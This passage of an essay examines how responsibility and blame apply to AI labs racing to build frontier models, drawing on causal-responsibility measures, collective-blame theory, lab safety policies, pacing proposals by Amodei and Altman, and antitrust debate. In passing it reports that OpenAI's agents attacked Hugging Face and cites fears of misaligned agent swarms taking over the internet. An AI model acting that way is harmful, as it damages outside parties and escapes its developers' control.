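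In their example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Both helped cause the failure to meet. But going to the other place would have been just as much of a gamble, so neither had an option that made the failure less likely, and neither is responsible for it.

The two labs differ from the two friends because Lab A could have avoided being a cause of the attack by holding back its system. The attack would have happened anyway, but the condition is that A had an opportunity to avoid contributing, not that it could have prevented the attack. Braham and van Hees describe taking that opportunity as doing your best by choosing the option least likely to make you a cause. As long as holding back was a reasonable option, A and B are both responsible and there is no responsibility void.

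A race could still produce real voids. Suppose two labs each have to choose one of two formats for reporting dangerous flaws, without knowing the other's choice. They choose different formats, and a warning gets lost between them. The labs are in the friends' position if neither could have consulted the other, but not if they could have made a phone call and didn't.

The main result in *Voids or Fragmentation* is that, when no single person can force whichever outcome she likes, a decision procedure can guarantee that there are no voids only if it allows responsibility to fragment. Responsibility fragments when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Suppose a hiring committee splits equally between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chairman's vote gives Ben the job. Ben and Alice work in the same field. A member who voted for Alice is then responsible for the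 department's hiring someone in that field but not for its hiring a man, while a member who voted for Charlie is responsible for its hiring a man but not for its hiring someone in that field.

No lab can determine the outcome of an AI race alone, so we should expect responsibility for it to be divided among several labs. One lab might have to answer for showing rivals that a risky method works, another for publishing a model that anybody can copy, and a third for releasing its own version without finishing the tests. Each could truthfully say that it isn't responsible for the whole disaster, but that wouldn't clear it of all responsibility.

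Causing harm isn't enough for blame if the conduct was otherwise innocent. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) discuss Hardin's pasture and point out that taking livestock to graze isn't intrinsically wrong. If it is wrong, that is because of how many others are doing the same. Some conduct in an AI race is like this, such as hiring more engineers. Releasing a model that the firm's own staff think is unsafe is different, because it would be wrong even if no other lab existed.

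### How much responsibility is left

Even if Lab A is a cause, it seems less responsible when several others did the same thing than when everything depended on it. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure this. They begin with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters was decisive. If he wins 11–0, no single vote mattered, yet it was the votes that elected him. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count how many other things would have to change before a given voter became decisive. If *k* is the smallest such number, the voter's degree of responsibility is

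1/(*k* + 1).

In the 6–5 election *k* is 0, so each of the winner's supporters scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch sides before one voter could change the result, so each scores 1/6. Something that isn't a cause scores 0.

The same formula works for labs. Suppose one release of a dangerous system is enough to cause the harm, and all five labs release it. A lab would be decisive only if the other four held back, so *k* is 4 and each lab scores 1/5. Now suppose it takes three racing labs to cause the harm, and all five race. A lab would be decisive only if two of the others stopped, so *k* is 2 and each lab scores 1/3.

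| How many labs it takes to cause the harm | How many take part | *k* | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Five | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Three | Three | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Three | Five | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Five | Five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The totals show that a lab can't work out its responsibility, measured this way, by dividing the harm by the number of firms. When five labs race and three would have been enough, their scores add up to 5/3, and when all five were necessary, they add up to 5. It seems right that the total can exceed 1. If two people have to turn their keys together to launch a missile, each is fully responsible for the launch.

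The scores give the excuse some support. A lab that would have scored 1 on its own scores only 1/5 when four others release the same system. According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people allocate responsibility. But a score of 1/5 doesn't mean the lab bears a fifth of the blame. Chockler and Halpern warn that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives people had, both of which matter morally. If blame depended only on the score, a reckless firm could become less blameworthy just because four equally reckless firms joined it.

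The result also depends on who acted first. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Billy scores 0 because his rock broke nothing. Suzy scores 1/2 if the only change we can make is to imagine that Billy didn't throw, and 1 if we can also hold fixed the fact that his rock didn't hit the bottle. Either way, a lab that releases a harmful system first scores at least 1/2 when one other lab was about to do the same.

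Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining blame as the responsibility a person could expect to bear given what she believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and one rifle has a live round while the rest have blanks. Only one marksman causes the death, but if none of them knows who has the live round, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Likewise, if ten labs released models knowing that one of the ten had a lethal flaw, but not which, nine would have caused no harm, but all ten would share the blame for taking the chance.

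An executive usually has to decide before she knows what her rival will do. Suppose that one release is enough for the harm and that she thinks there is a probability *p* that her only rival will release the same system at the same time. If the rival does, her score will be 1/2, and if not, it will be 1. Her degree of blame is therefore

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 1/2 = 1 − *p*/2.

If an executive is 90 per cent sure that her rival is ready, her degree of blame is 0.55, and if she is certain, it is still 0.5. Chockler and Halpern add that it may be fairer to use the beliefs a person should have had. If she had convinced herself without checking that her rival was ready, that belief would then not reduce her blame.

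The measure also misses some differences between firms. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example, restated here with three labs. The harm occurs if a large lab races or if two small labs both race. All three race. Each would become decisive if one of the others stopped, so each scores 1/2. Yet preventing the harm would have required the large lab to stop, along with either one of the small labs.

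The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result, does reflect this difference. If the labs agree to hold back one at a time, they can do so in six possible orders. The large lab's agreement is the one that finally prevents the harm in four of those orders, and each small lab's is in one, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Because these shares always add up to the whole, they are useful for comparing firms in one disaster, while Chockler and Halpern's scores are better suited to comparing different disasters.

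### Blame for not acting together

These scores all concern what each lab did while the others carried on, but a group may also deserve blame for failing to organise. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 people fishing in a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten people overfish. Each is nearly sure that at least ten others will overfish anyway, and each overfishes. Their predictions turn out to be correct, and all the fish die. An earlier definition based blame on how much a person thought she could change the probability of the outcome, and on what she would have had to give up to do so. By that definition each of them is almost blameless, even though the group as a whole is clearly to blame.

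Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the group could have done by coordinating, and what that would have cost. If the people at the lake shared no language, coordination was nearly impossible and they deserve little blame. If they could easily have agreed on fines, they deserve a lot. Whether they wanted to coordinate makes no difference, only whether they could have. In simplified form, the group's blame for not choosing some better plan is

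*d* × (*N* − *c*)/*N*,

where *d* is how much the plan would have reduced the probability of the harm, *c* is the extra cost of the plan, and *N* is a number larger than any cost in question, which sets how much costs count. The group's overall blame is its score for whichever plan makes this largest.

Suppose an agreement among five labs would have cut the probability of a disaster from 50 to 10 per cent, at a cost of 25 on a scale where *N* is 100. The group's blame is 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.3. If distrust and legal obstacles had raised the cost to 95, the group's blame would be 0.02. How much the group is to blame therefore depends largely on how hard it would have been to agree.

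Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, so five labs in identical positions would each get 0.06 of the 0.3. They chose this method because it is the only one that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's blame, renaming people doesn't change their shares, and a person who contributes more to the blame of every possible subgroup doesn't get a smaller share.

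Shares of blame may not need to add up to a fixed total. The philosopher David Cooper compared a group's wrongdoing to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount that each supplies. Blaming one lab's executives more also doesn't require blaming another's less. Compensation is different, because the victims' losses have a fixed total that somebody has to pay. The Shapley value therefore seems more suitable for dividing compensation than blame, and the researchers Ferey and Dehez have applied it to cases in which a court has to split damages.

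Friedenberg and Halpern's most useful example for an AI race is a committee of seven voting on a bill that needs four votes. All seven think it should pass, but each might gain by voting against it as long as it passes anyway. Five vote no, and the bill fails. Besides voting yes, each could have joined with others to put pressure on the whole committee. Labs could similarly want everyone else to follow a safety rule without following it themselves.

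One member voted no thinking that each of her colleagues was 60 per cent likely to vote yes, and her share of the blame is about 0.073. Another voted no thinking that the figure was 40 per cent, and her share is about 0.125. The second member is more to blame because the less likely the bill was to pass without help, the more it mattered that somebody organise support. This is nearly the reverse of the excuse from alternative cause. An executive who is fairly sure that her rivals will be reckless has a reason to give up on restraint, but she also has more reason to seek an agreement with them. Blame falls again if the others are so unlikely to cooperate that no pressure would help. Even a member who voted yes can get a small share, about 0.022 in the example, for not doing more to persuade the rest.

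### Would somebody else really have done it?

So far, the executive's claim that a rival would have done the same has been taken as true, but it is often less certain than she makes it sound. For it to be fully true, a rival must have been able and willing to do the same thing without the firm's help, at about the same time and with the same results.

It matters how many others could take a firm's place. Stewart distinguishes the companies in South Africa, which had many possible replacements, from Bout, who was one of a much smaller group able to get weapons into Angola, so it is more speculative to say that another dealer would have taken his place. Frontier AI is closer to Bout's market. Only a few firms have the computing power, money and experienced researchers to train the most capable models, and a newcomer can't acquire these resources quickly. If one of these firms stopped, its staff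 and customers might well go to the others, but that would take time.

Executives who argue that a rival would have done the same can point to how quickly rivals catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and reported that it performed about as well as o1. Researchers also change jobs and take what they know with them, and rival labs often pursue the same ideas at once. But catching up has sometimes taken longer. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no rival released a clearly better model for about a year.

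However, the excuse depends on how fast a rival would have got there alone, which this evidence of how fast it can follow doesn't establish. Several labs were experimenting with similar reasoning methods before o1, but its release showed everyone that large investments in them would pay off. OpenAI's release may therefore have sped up DeepSeek's work. A firm can't use a rival's readiness as an excuse if it helped to make the rival ready. Better evidence would be records showing that the rival had reached the same result and decided to release it before learning what the firm had done.

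Even if a rival would certainly have done the same, it might have done so later. If a firm releases a dangerous capability four months before anyone else would have, it can't say that it made no difference, because hospitals and governments had four months less to prepare. Unlike the colour of the broken vase, that lost time is itself a harm, so it isn't artificial to include it in the description of what the firm caused. These gains in speed can also add up when each model builds on the one before. If six releases in a row each bring the next step forward by two months, the field ends up a year ahead.

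A rival's replacement might also have had better or worse safeguards. If they would have been worse, the executive may want to argue that her firm's release was justified. Rivals also respond to what a firm does, so an executive who treats their plans as fixed ignores her own influence on them. If a leading lab credibly slowed down, others might rush to fill the gap, or they might take the chance to slow down too, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts.

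The excuse is weaker still when several firms use it together. Any one of the three leading labs might be replaceable while the other two carry on, but that doesn't mean anyone could quickly replace all three. Each may be right that its own departure would change little, even though the pace of the whole field may depend on the three together. So what the firms would have to give up to reach an agreement matters more than whether any one of them was necessary.

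Replaceability varies inside a firm too. An engineer who is one of hundreds doing similar work can plausibly say the company would have replaced her within weeks. That claim is less convincing from a small team that pursued an unpopular idea until it worked, since nobody else may have been trying. A lab that outbids its rivals for a particular researcher would also struggle to argue that anybody would have done the work, because it was betting that few other people could.

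## What does one firm owe when its rivals will not stop?

An executive may accept that her firm is one cause of a dangerous race and still say that stopping alone would barely reduce the danger, because four other developers would carry on. This defence differs from the claim that a rival would have released the same model. It holds even if nobody takes her firm's place, as long as the total risk is much larger than her firm's part in it. Philosophers have mostly studied this defence in cases such as pollution, where millions of people each contribute a tiny amount.

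### Small parts in a large harm

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), asks whether it is wrong to go for a Sunday drive, for fun, in a car that burns a lot of petrol. He thinks climate change is a serious problem, but he tries one moral principle after another and finds none that shows the drive to be wrong. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of the harm from climate change. He compares it to pouring a quart of water into a river that is going to flood anyway.

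Sinnott-Armstrong judges another case more harshly. Five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and a sixth joins them, though three would be enough. The sixth push is unnecessary too, but he counts it as a cause because the sixth person means to harm the passenger and because pushing people off cliffs is unusual. AI developers don't mean to harm anyone, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so they can't say, as the driver can, that they are only doing what everybody does.

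Sinnott-Armstrong still thinks people should press their governments to act, but he sees nothing wrong with enjoying the drive while campaigning to make such drives illegal. Executives who keep building while they ask for regulation are in much the same position.

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* argues against the idea that tiny harms don't count. In its example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit leaves believing that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the larger harm it contributes to.

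In Derek Parfit's grimmer version, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, an AI firm could not clear itself just by showing that its own release added almost nothing to the danger.

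Parfit's view of when people must act together to do good is more favourable to the firm. He thinks each member of a group ought to do her part if she knows that the group would help people by acting together and believes that enough of the others will act. Without that belief, this argument no longer applies, and she may do more good some other way. So an executive who expects her rivals to race can say that her restraint would not contribute to a successful joint effort. But she needs good grounds for expecting them to race, and she may be able to change what they do.

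Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argues that the chance of making a big difference explains most of these cases. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but one in 25 triggers an order that leads the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands can therefore expect to cause 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken's worth of suffering, the same as if the farm had killed a bird just for her.

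Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that some harms have no trigger. A thousand imperceptible increases may take a victim from comfort to agony without any particular increase making him feel worse, just as there may be no particular grain whose removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap. If so, no button press has even a small chance of making the difference, and Kagan's calculation gives the torturers no reason to stop.

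### From millions of drivers to five developers

Nefsky's objection matters less in a market with five developers, because one of them leaving would be noticeable. Kagan's calculation is also easier to do. In the earlier example, three racing labs are enough to make the whole field dangerous, so one lab's decision whether to stop settles the outcome only if exactly two of the other four race. If each of the four races independently with probability *r*, the chance of this is 6*r*²(1 − *r*)². The last column below shows how many times greater the harm would have to be than the loss from stopping for stopping to be better in expectation.

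| Chance that each rival races | Chance that one lab's choice settles the outcome | How much larger the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 37.5 per cent | 2.7 times |
| 90 per cent | 4.9 per cent | 21 times |
| 99 per cent | 0.06 per cent | 1,700 times |

Suppose stopping would cost a firm $10 billion and each rival is 90 per cent likely to race. The firm should then stop if the harm would exceed about $206 billion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By his own estimate, "it would barely change anything" might not be a good enough reason to carry on.

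The numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation should also count what the public would lose if the firm stopped. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to bring such cures sooner. The result also depends heavily on the probabilities. If an executive is certain that all four rivals will race, she has no chance of changing the outcome by stopping, so the calculation gives her no reason to stop. Under Parfit's principle, she could still be acting wrongly by taking part in a set of acts that together cause harm, even though stopping would save no one.

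### When "everyone's doing it" is a good reason

Business managers often face a milder version of this choice. Ronald Green, in *When Is "Everyone's Doing It" a Moral Justification?* (1991), proposed five conditions for when a common but undesirable practice becomes acceptable because competitors follow it. Roughly, they concern how heavily and unfairly holding back would burden the manager and the people she is responsible for, whether holding back would do much to reduce the harm, and whether joining in would wrong others or encourage them to behave worse.

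A lab in an AI race could be justified in doing some things because its rivals do them. Suppose a lab used to publish its training methods but stops because its rivals copy them and publish nothing in return. Continuing to publish alone would put it at an unfair disadvantage. When it stops, other researchers lose access to its new methods, but nobody is put in danger.

Cutting a month of safety tests because rivals cut theirs is much harder to defend. Testing for longer is a real burden, and it is unfair that careless firms profit from it. But the risk falls mostly on outsiders who never agreed to it, and a shorter test at one leading lab gives the rest a reason to shorten theirs. Refusing to cut the tests might also do some good, as the fishing and voting examples suggested, by making it easier to persuade the other firms.

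Green's conditions are useful because an executive who applies them cannot conclude that she may do as others do just because restraint would hurt her firm. They give her less guidance on what to do instead when the practice is dangerous and refusing alone really would achieve little.

### A duty to organise

Virginia Held argued that people in this position can have a duty to organise. In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), she imagines strangers on an underground train who watch one passenger attack another, though together they could easily stop the attack. Held thinks we can blame them as a group for doing nothing, even though they have no leader and no way of making decisions, because any reasonable person could see what to do.

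In her second case, a building collapses and traps a man who is bleeding badly. Three passers-by could free him by working together, but they disagree about how to move the beams, and he dies while they argue. The right method wasn't obvious, so Held doesn't blame them for failing to use it. She thinks we can still blame them for failing to agree on a way of choosing a method.

The frontier developers are more like the passers-by at the collapsed building, because it isn't obvious how much they should slow down, what they should measure or who should check. But their leaders know one another, employ lawyers and have had years to organize, while the passers-by had minutes. It is therefore reasonable to expect them to set up some way of deciding how much to slow down, even if they can't be blamed for not knowing the answer.

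If stopping alone would achieve nothing, the executive may not have to stop, but she does have to try to bring about an agreement under which stopping would work. She could propose terms, open her firm to inspection or lobby for a law. If she makes a serious offer and the others refuse, she has done much of what Held asks. An executive who has never made such an offer can't excuse herself by saying that her rivals won't stop, because nobody has asked them to. Even a serious offer would not justify everything she did afterwards, and if the talks failed, it would still be wrong to release a model that her own staff think is unsafe.

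### Promises that depend on rivals

A firm's natural offer is to promise to slow down if its rivals do. Such promises could be enough in an assurance game, where each lab prefers restraint as long as its rivals also hold back. But if every lab makes this promise and waits for the others to start, they can all keep racing without breaking their word. The promise therefore needs a date, a measure of compliance, and someone who can confirm that the others have met it.

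A company can also set the opposite condition and promise to be careful unless its rivals are careless. This protects the company from falling behind, but it does little to bring about an agreement, because rivals learn that their carelessness will lower the company's standards too.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved in this direction. In the first version, in 2023, the company pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to keep them safe. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk Anthropic added would be small. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

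Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause even if competitors did not. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

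Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried in the same article that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The condition about a lead also fails when two firms are level at the front. Neither has a significant lead, so under a rule like this neither would have to pause, although together they set the pace for everyone. Asking more of a firm that is clearly ahead still makes some sense, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader sets the level of risk.

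OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can prevent less of the harm once somebody else has made the world more dangerous.

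These limits make the clause better than a plain right to match rivals, and the duty to announce a change would at least let outsiders object. But if every developer adopted the clause, they could all end up only slightly above the standard of the least careful one. The condition about overall risk also makes it easy to make the mistake that Glover and Parfit describe. If five firms each add a percentage point of risk because they consider it too small to be meaningful, together they add about five percentage points.

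The clause may not be OpenAI's settled position today. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the older frameworks had been good for their time but had covered finished models and not how companies develop them, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). He added that no competitive pressure within America should justify recklessness. That is hard to reconcile with a clause that lets one American firm relax its safeguards because another has done so.

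### What the companies now offer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. He thinks they would learn a great deal from today's models, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

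The essay proposes three steps, and the first is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. It promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this would need government support for legal reasons. The third step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

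So Anthropic offered inspection on its own but made any general slowing depend on others. A good argument for this order is that inspection shows whether anybody is slowing down, which companies in an assurance game need to know. In a passage in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says that passing laws takes time and that companies should meanwhile work together on voluntary standards.

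Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, went further. He proposed a law with five elements, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
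- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and no company could go past one without matching improvements in safety.

The essay also describes what Anthropic is doing without a law requiring it. The company has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow. Anthropic is also trying out its own waiting period, which lasts 14 days, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

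A firm that waits 60 days alone loses 60 days to its rivals, but if a law requires the wait, it loses no time to any rival the law covers. The gap between 14 days and 60 is therefore not hypocrisy, though it does show how much Anthropic was willing to give up by itself. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop them without breaking a promise.

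One promise in the second essay doesn't depend on what rivals do. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that he doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic would realise this in time. Since the promise depends only on what the company believes, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had kept it.

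Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours later. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety improves. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards. They also say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same.

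NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers to publish its models' perplexity figures unilaterally. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and considers the figures commercially sensitive, so publishing them puts it at some disadvantage and gives rivals some warning of its progress.

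The thresholds depend on what other labs agree to. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. A conditional promise also needs a measure that everyone trusts, and perplexity isn't one yet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is difficult to compare between labs and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures from its own internal code, which outsiders can't inspect.

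### Whether slowing down serves the leaders

Many critics think the leading companies call for restraint to protect their position. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that an audit costs a large company and a start-up about the same, so requiring audits hurts the start-up more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar argument and adds that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to his company. It also reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The rating agencies of the financial crisis, which were also paid by the firms they assessed, are an uncomfortable precedent.

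Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls the plan a classic way of raising rivals' costs. A company takes on a burden voluntarily, then asks the state to impose it on competitors who would find it harder to bear. The article uses economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" for campaigns in which moralists and profiteers want the same rule. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed legal competition.

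Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is winning it. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic's stake in the answer has grown since he wrote. It listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later.

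These critics show that Anthropic could profit from the rules it wants, which is a good reason to examine the terms closely but doesn't show that the rules are bad. The Baptists may have been right to oppose Sunday drinking even if bootleggers profited from the ban. Some of the terms in the second essay also address the criticism. The law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would not have to pay for audits, though one that reached the frontier would face higher costs than Anthropic did when it was growing. Townhall complained that the first essay never mentioned liability for harm, but the second says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued.

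Other critics say the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A ban would not protect any company's lead in building superintelligence, so it avoids the charge of favouritism, though it might leave today's leaders ahead in the market for weaker systems.

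Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a pact to slow development raises serious problems under the act, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. An existing law on joint research gives such a pact only partial protection.

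Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the US government mediated the companies' discussions, or at least enabled them. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) describes this as asking for an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Senator Josh Hawley has also objected to an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

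Suspicion is reasonable, because a safety pact and a cartel can look alike from outside. In both, competitors agree to release less than they could. The terms of the agreement could still show the difference. A pact that lets each firm release a product once it passes a published safety test restricts only unsafe products. But if the firms privately divide up release dates, they protect one another's profits whether or not the products are safe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether such cooperation needs special protection.

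The dispute affects how much blame the companies deserve for not reaching an agreement. If the law does forbid one, an agreement is harder to make, and the group deserves less blame under Friedenberg and Halpern's measure. But Altman wrote on 14 September that companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation to start building trust, and that they should first do what they can themselves. Antitrust law does not stop a single firm from admitting inspectors, publishing its safety tests or asking Congress for a law that would bind it. At most, the law excuses the companies for not setting a joint speed limit, and only if they have also asked the government to set one.

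### Testing an offer for good faith

A firm that says it would slow down if others did may be sincere, or may be making an offer it expects nobody to accept. To help judge which, outsiders can look at whether the terms are verifiable, whether the firm has made sacrifices, and whether it supports rules that would bind it.

A term is verifiable if outsiders could find out that the firm had broken it. Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators comes closest. Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the labs have not given evaluators everything they promised, because the labs also have trade secrets to protect. Nobody could make a similar complaint about a promise to stop if the company ever changes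 its mind about safety, because outsiders could not check whether the company had broken it.

A step that sets a firm back is evidence that it means what it says, because an insincere firm would be less likely to take it. Six weeks is a real setback for a company that has just sold shares to the public, and Amodei says that no security incident forced the delay. UA.News notes that smaller research projects have continued, which makes up some but not all of the lost time. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost". That pause followed a failure of OpenAI's own safeguards, so it is weaker evidence that the company would hold back when nothing had gone wrong.

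Support for binding rules matters most if the firm is in a prisoner's dilemma, where only an outside penalty can make restraint serve its interests. Amodei asks for a law under which regulators could block his own company's training runs, and says that voluntary measures are not enough. The OpenAI post gives governments no specific role, but one post's omission doesn't show that the company opposes legislation. Stating support for a law also commits a firm to little until there is a bill to vote on. Amodei proposes capability thresholds but no values for them, and a threshold just above Anthropic's latest model would restrict Anthropic far more than one just above its rivals' models. Naming a limit that his own company would reach first, and then lobbying for it, would be stronger evidence of good faith.

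## Does competition leave executives without a choice?

When an executive offers to slow down if her rivals do, she assumes that her firm could slow down. When criticized, executives often deny this and say competition left them no choice. They are using the excuse of compulsion, which means denying that they met Thompson's second condition, that the person acted freely.

### The captain in the storm

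In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counts an act as forced when its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries him off. A harder case is a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would ordinarily throw goods away, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and his crew. Aristotle calls such acts mixed but thinks they are closer to voluntary, because the captain moves his own limbs and decides that losing the cargo is better than losing the ship.

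So the captain did choose, and we judge him by the options he had. Thompson applies the example to officials who say "I had no choice". Having few options doesn't remove their responsibility, but anyone who praises or blames them has to say which alternatives were realistically available. The regulators in the Gulf of Mexico may have had to let oil companies take the greater risks of deep-water drilling, but they could still have insisted that the companies spend more on safety to match.

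Even if a lab had to stay at the frontier, that wouldn't explain why it cut its safety tests. A lab can stay in the market and still delay a model's release by a month, offer it to a few customers first, or switch off its most dangerous abilities. An executive who claims to have had no choice has to show that these options were unavailable too.

The captain also sacrifices property to save lives. An executive who shortens safety tests to keep her customers is risking lives to save property, and most of the people she puts at risk never chose to take part in the venture. She would be more like the captain if she gave up some customers to make the model safer.

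### How duress differs from losing customers

Duress excuses people who give in to a threat that we couldn't reasonably expect them to resist. The Model Penal Code, a model law that many American states have drawn on, limits the defence to unlawful force, or the threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. A cashier who opens the safe at gunpoint has this defence because, although she could have refused, that would have been too much to ask. An executive could therefore admit that she had a choice and still argue that refusing to race would have been too much to ask.

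She stands to lose customers, revenue, perhaps her job and at worst the company. Courts have rarely treated the threat of such losses as duress, even in contract law, where duress does not require a threat of violence. In *Pao On v Lau Yiu Long* (1979), one side refused to complete an agreement unless the other signed a guarantee. The Privy Council, then the highest court for Hong Kong, held that this was only commercial pressure and enforced the guarantee.

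Aristotle argues that attractive things can't compel us. If they could, everything we do would be forced, because people always act for the sake of something attractive. Similarly, if the prospect of losing sales compelled companies, they would hardly ever be responsible for what they did to make money.

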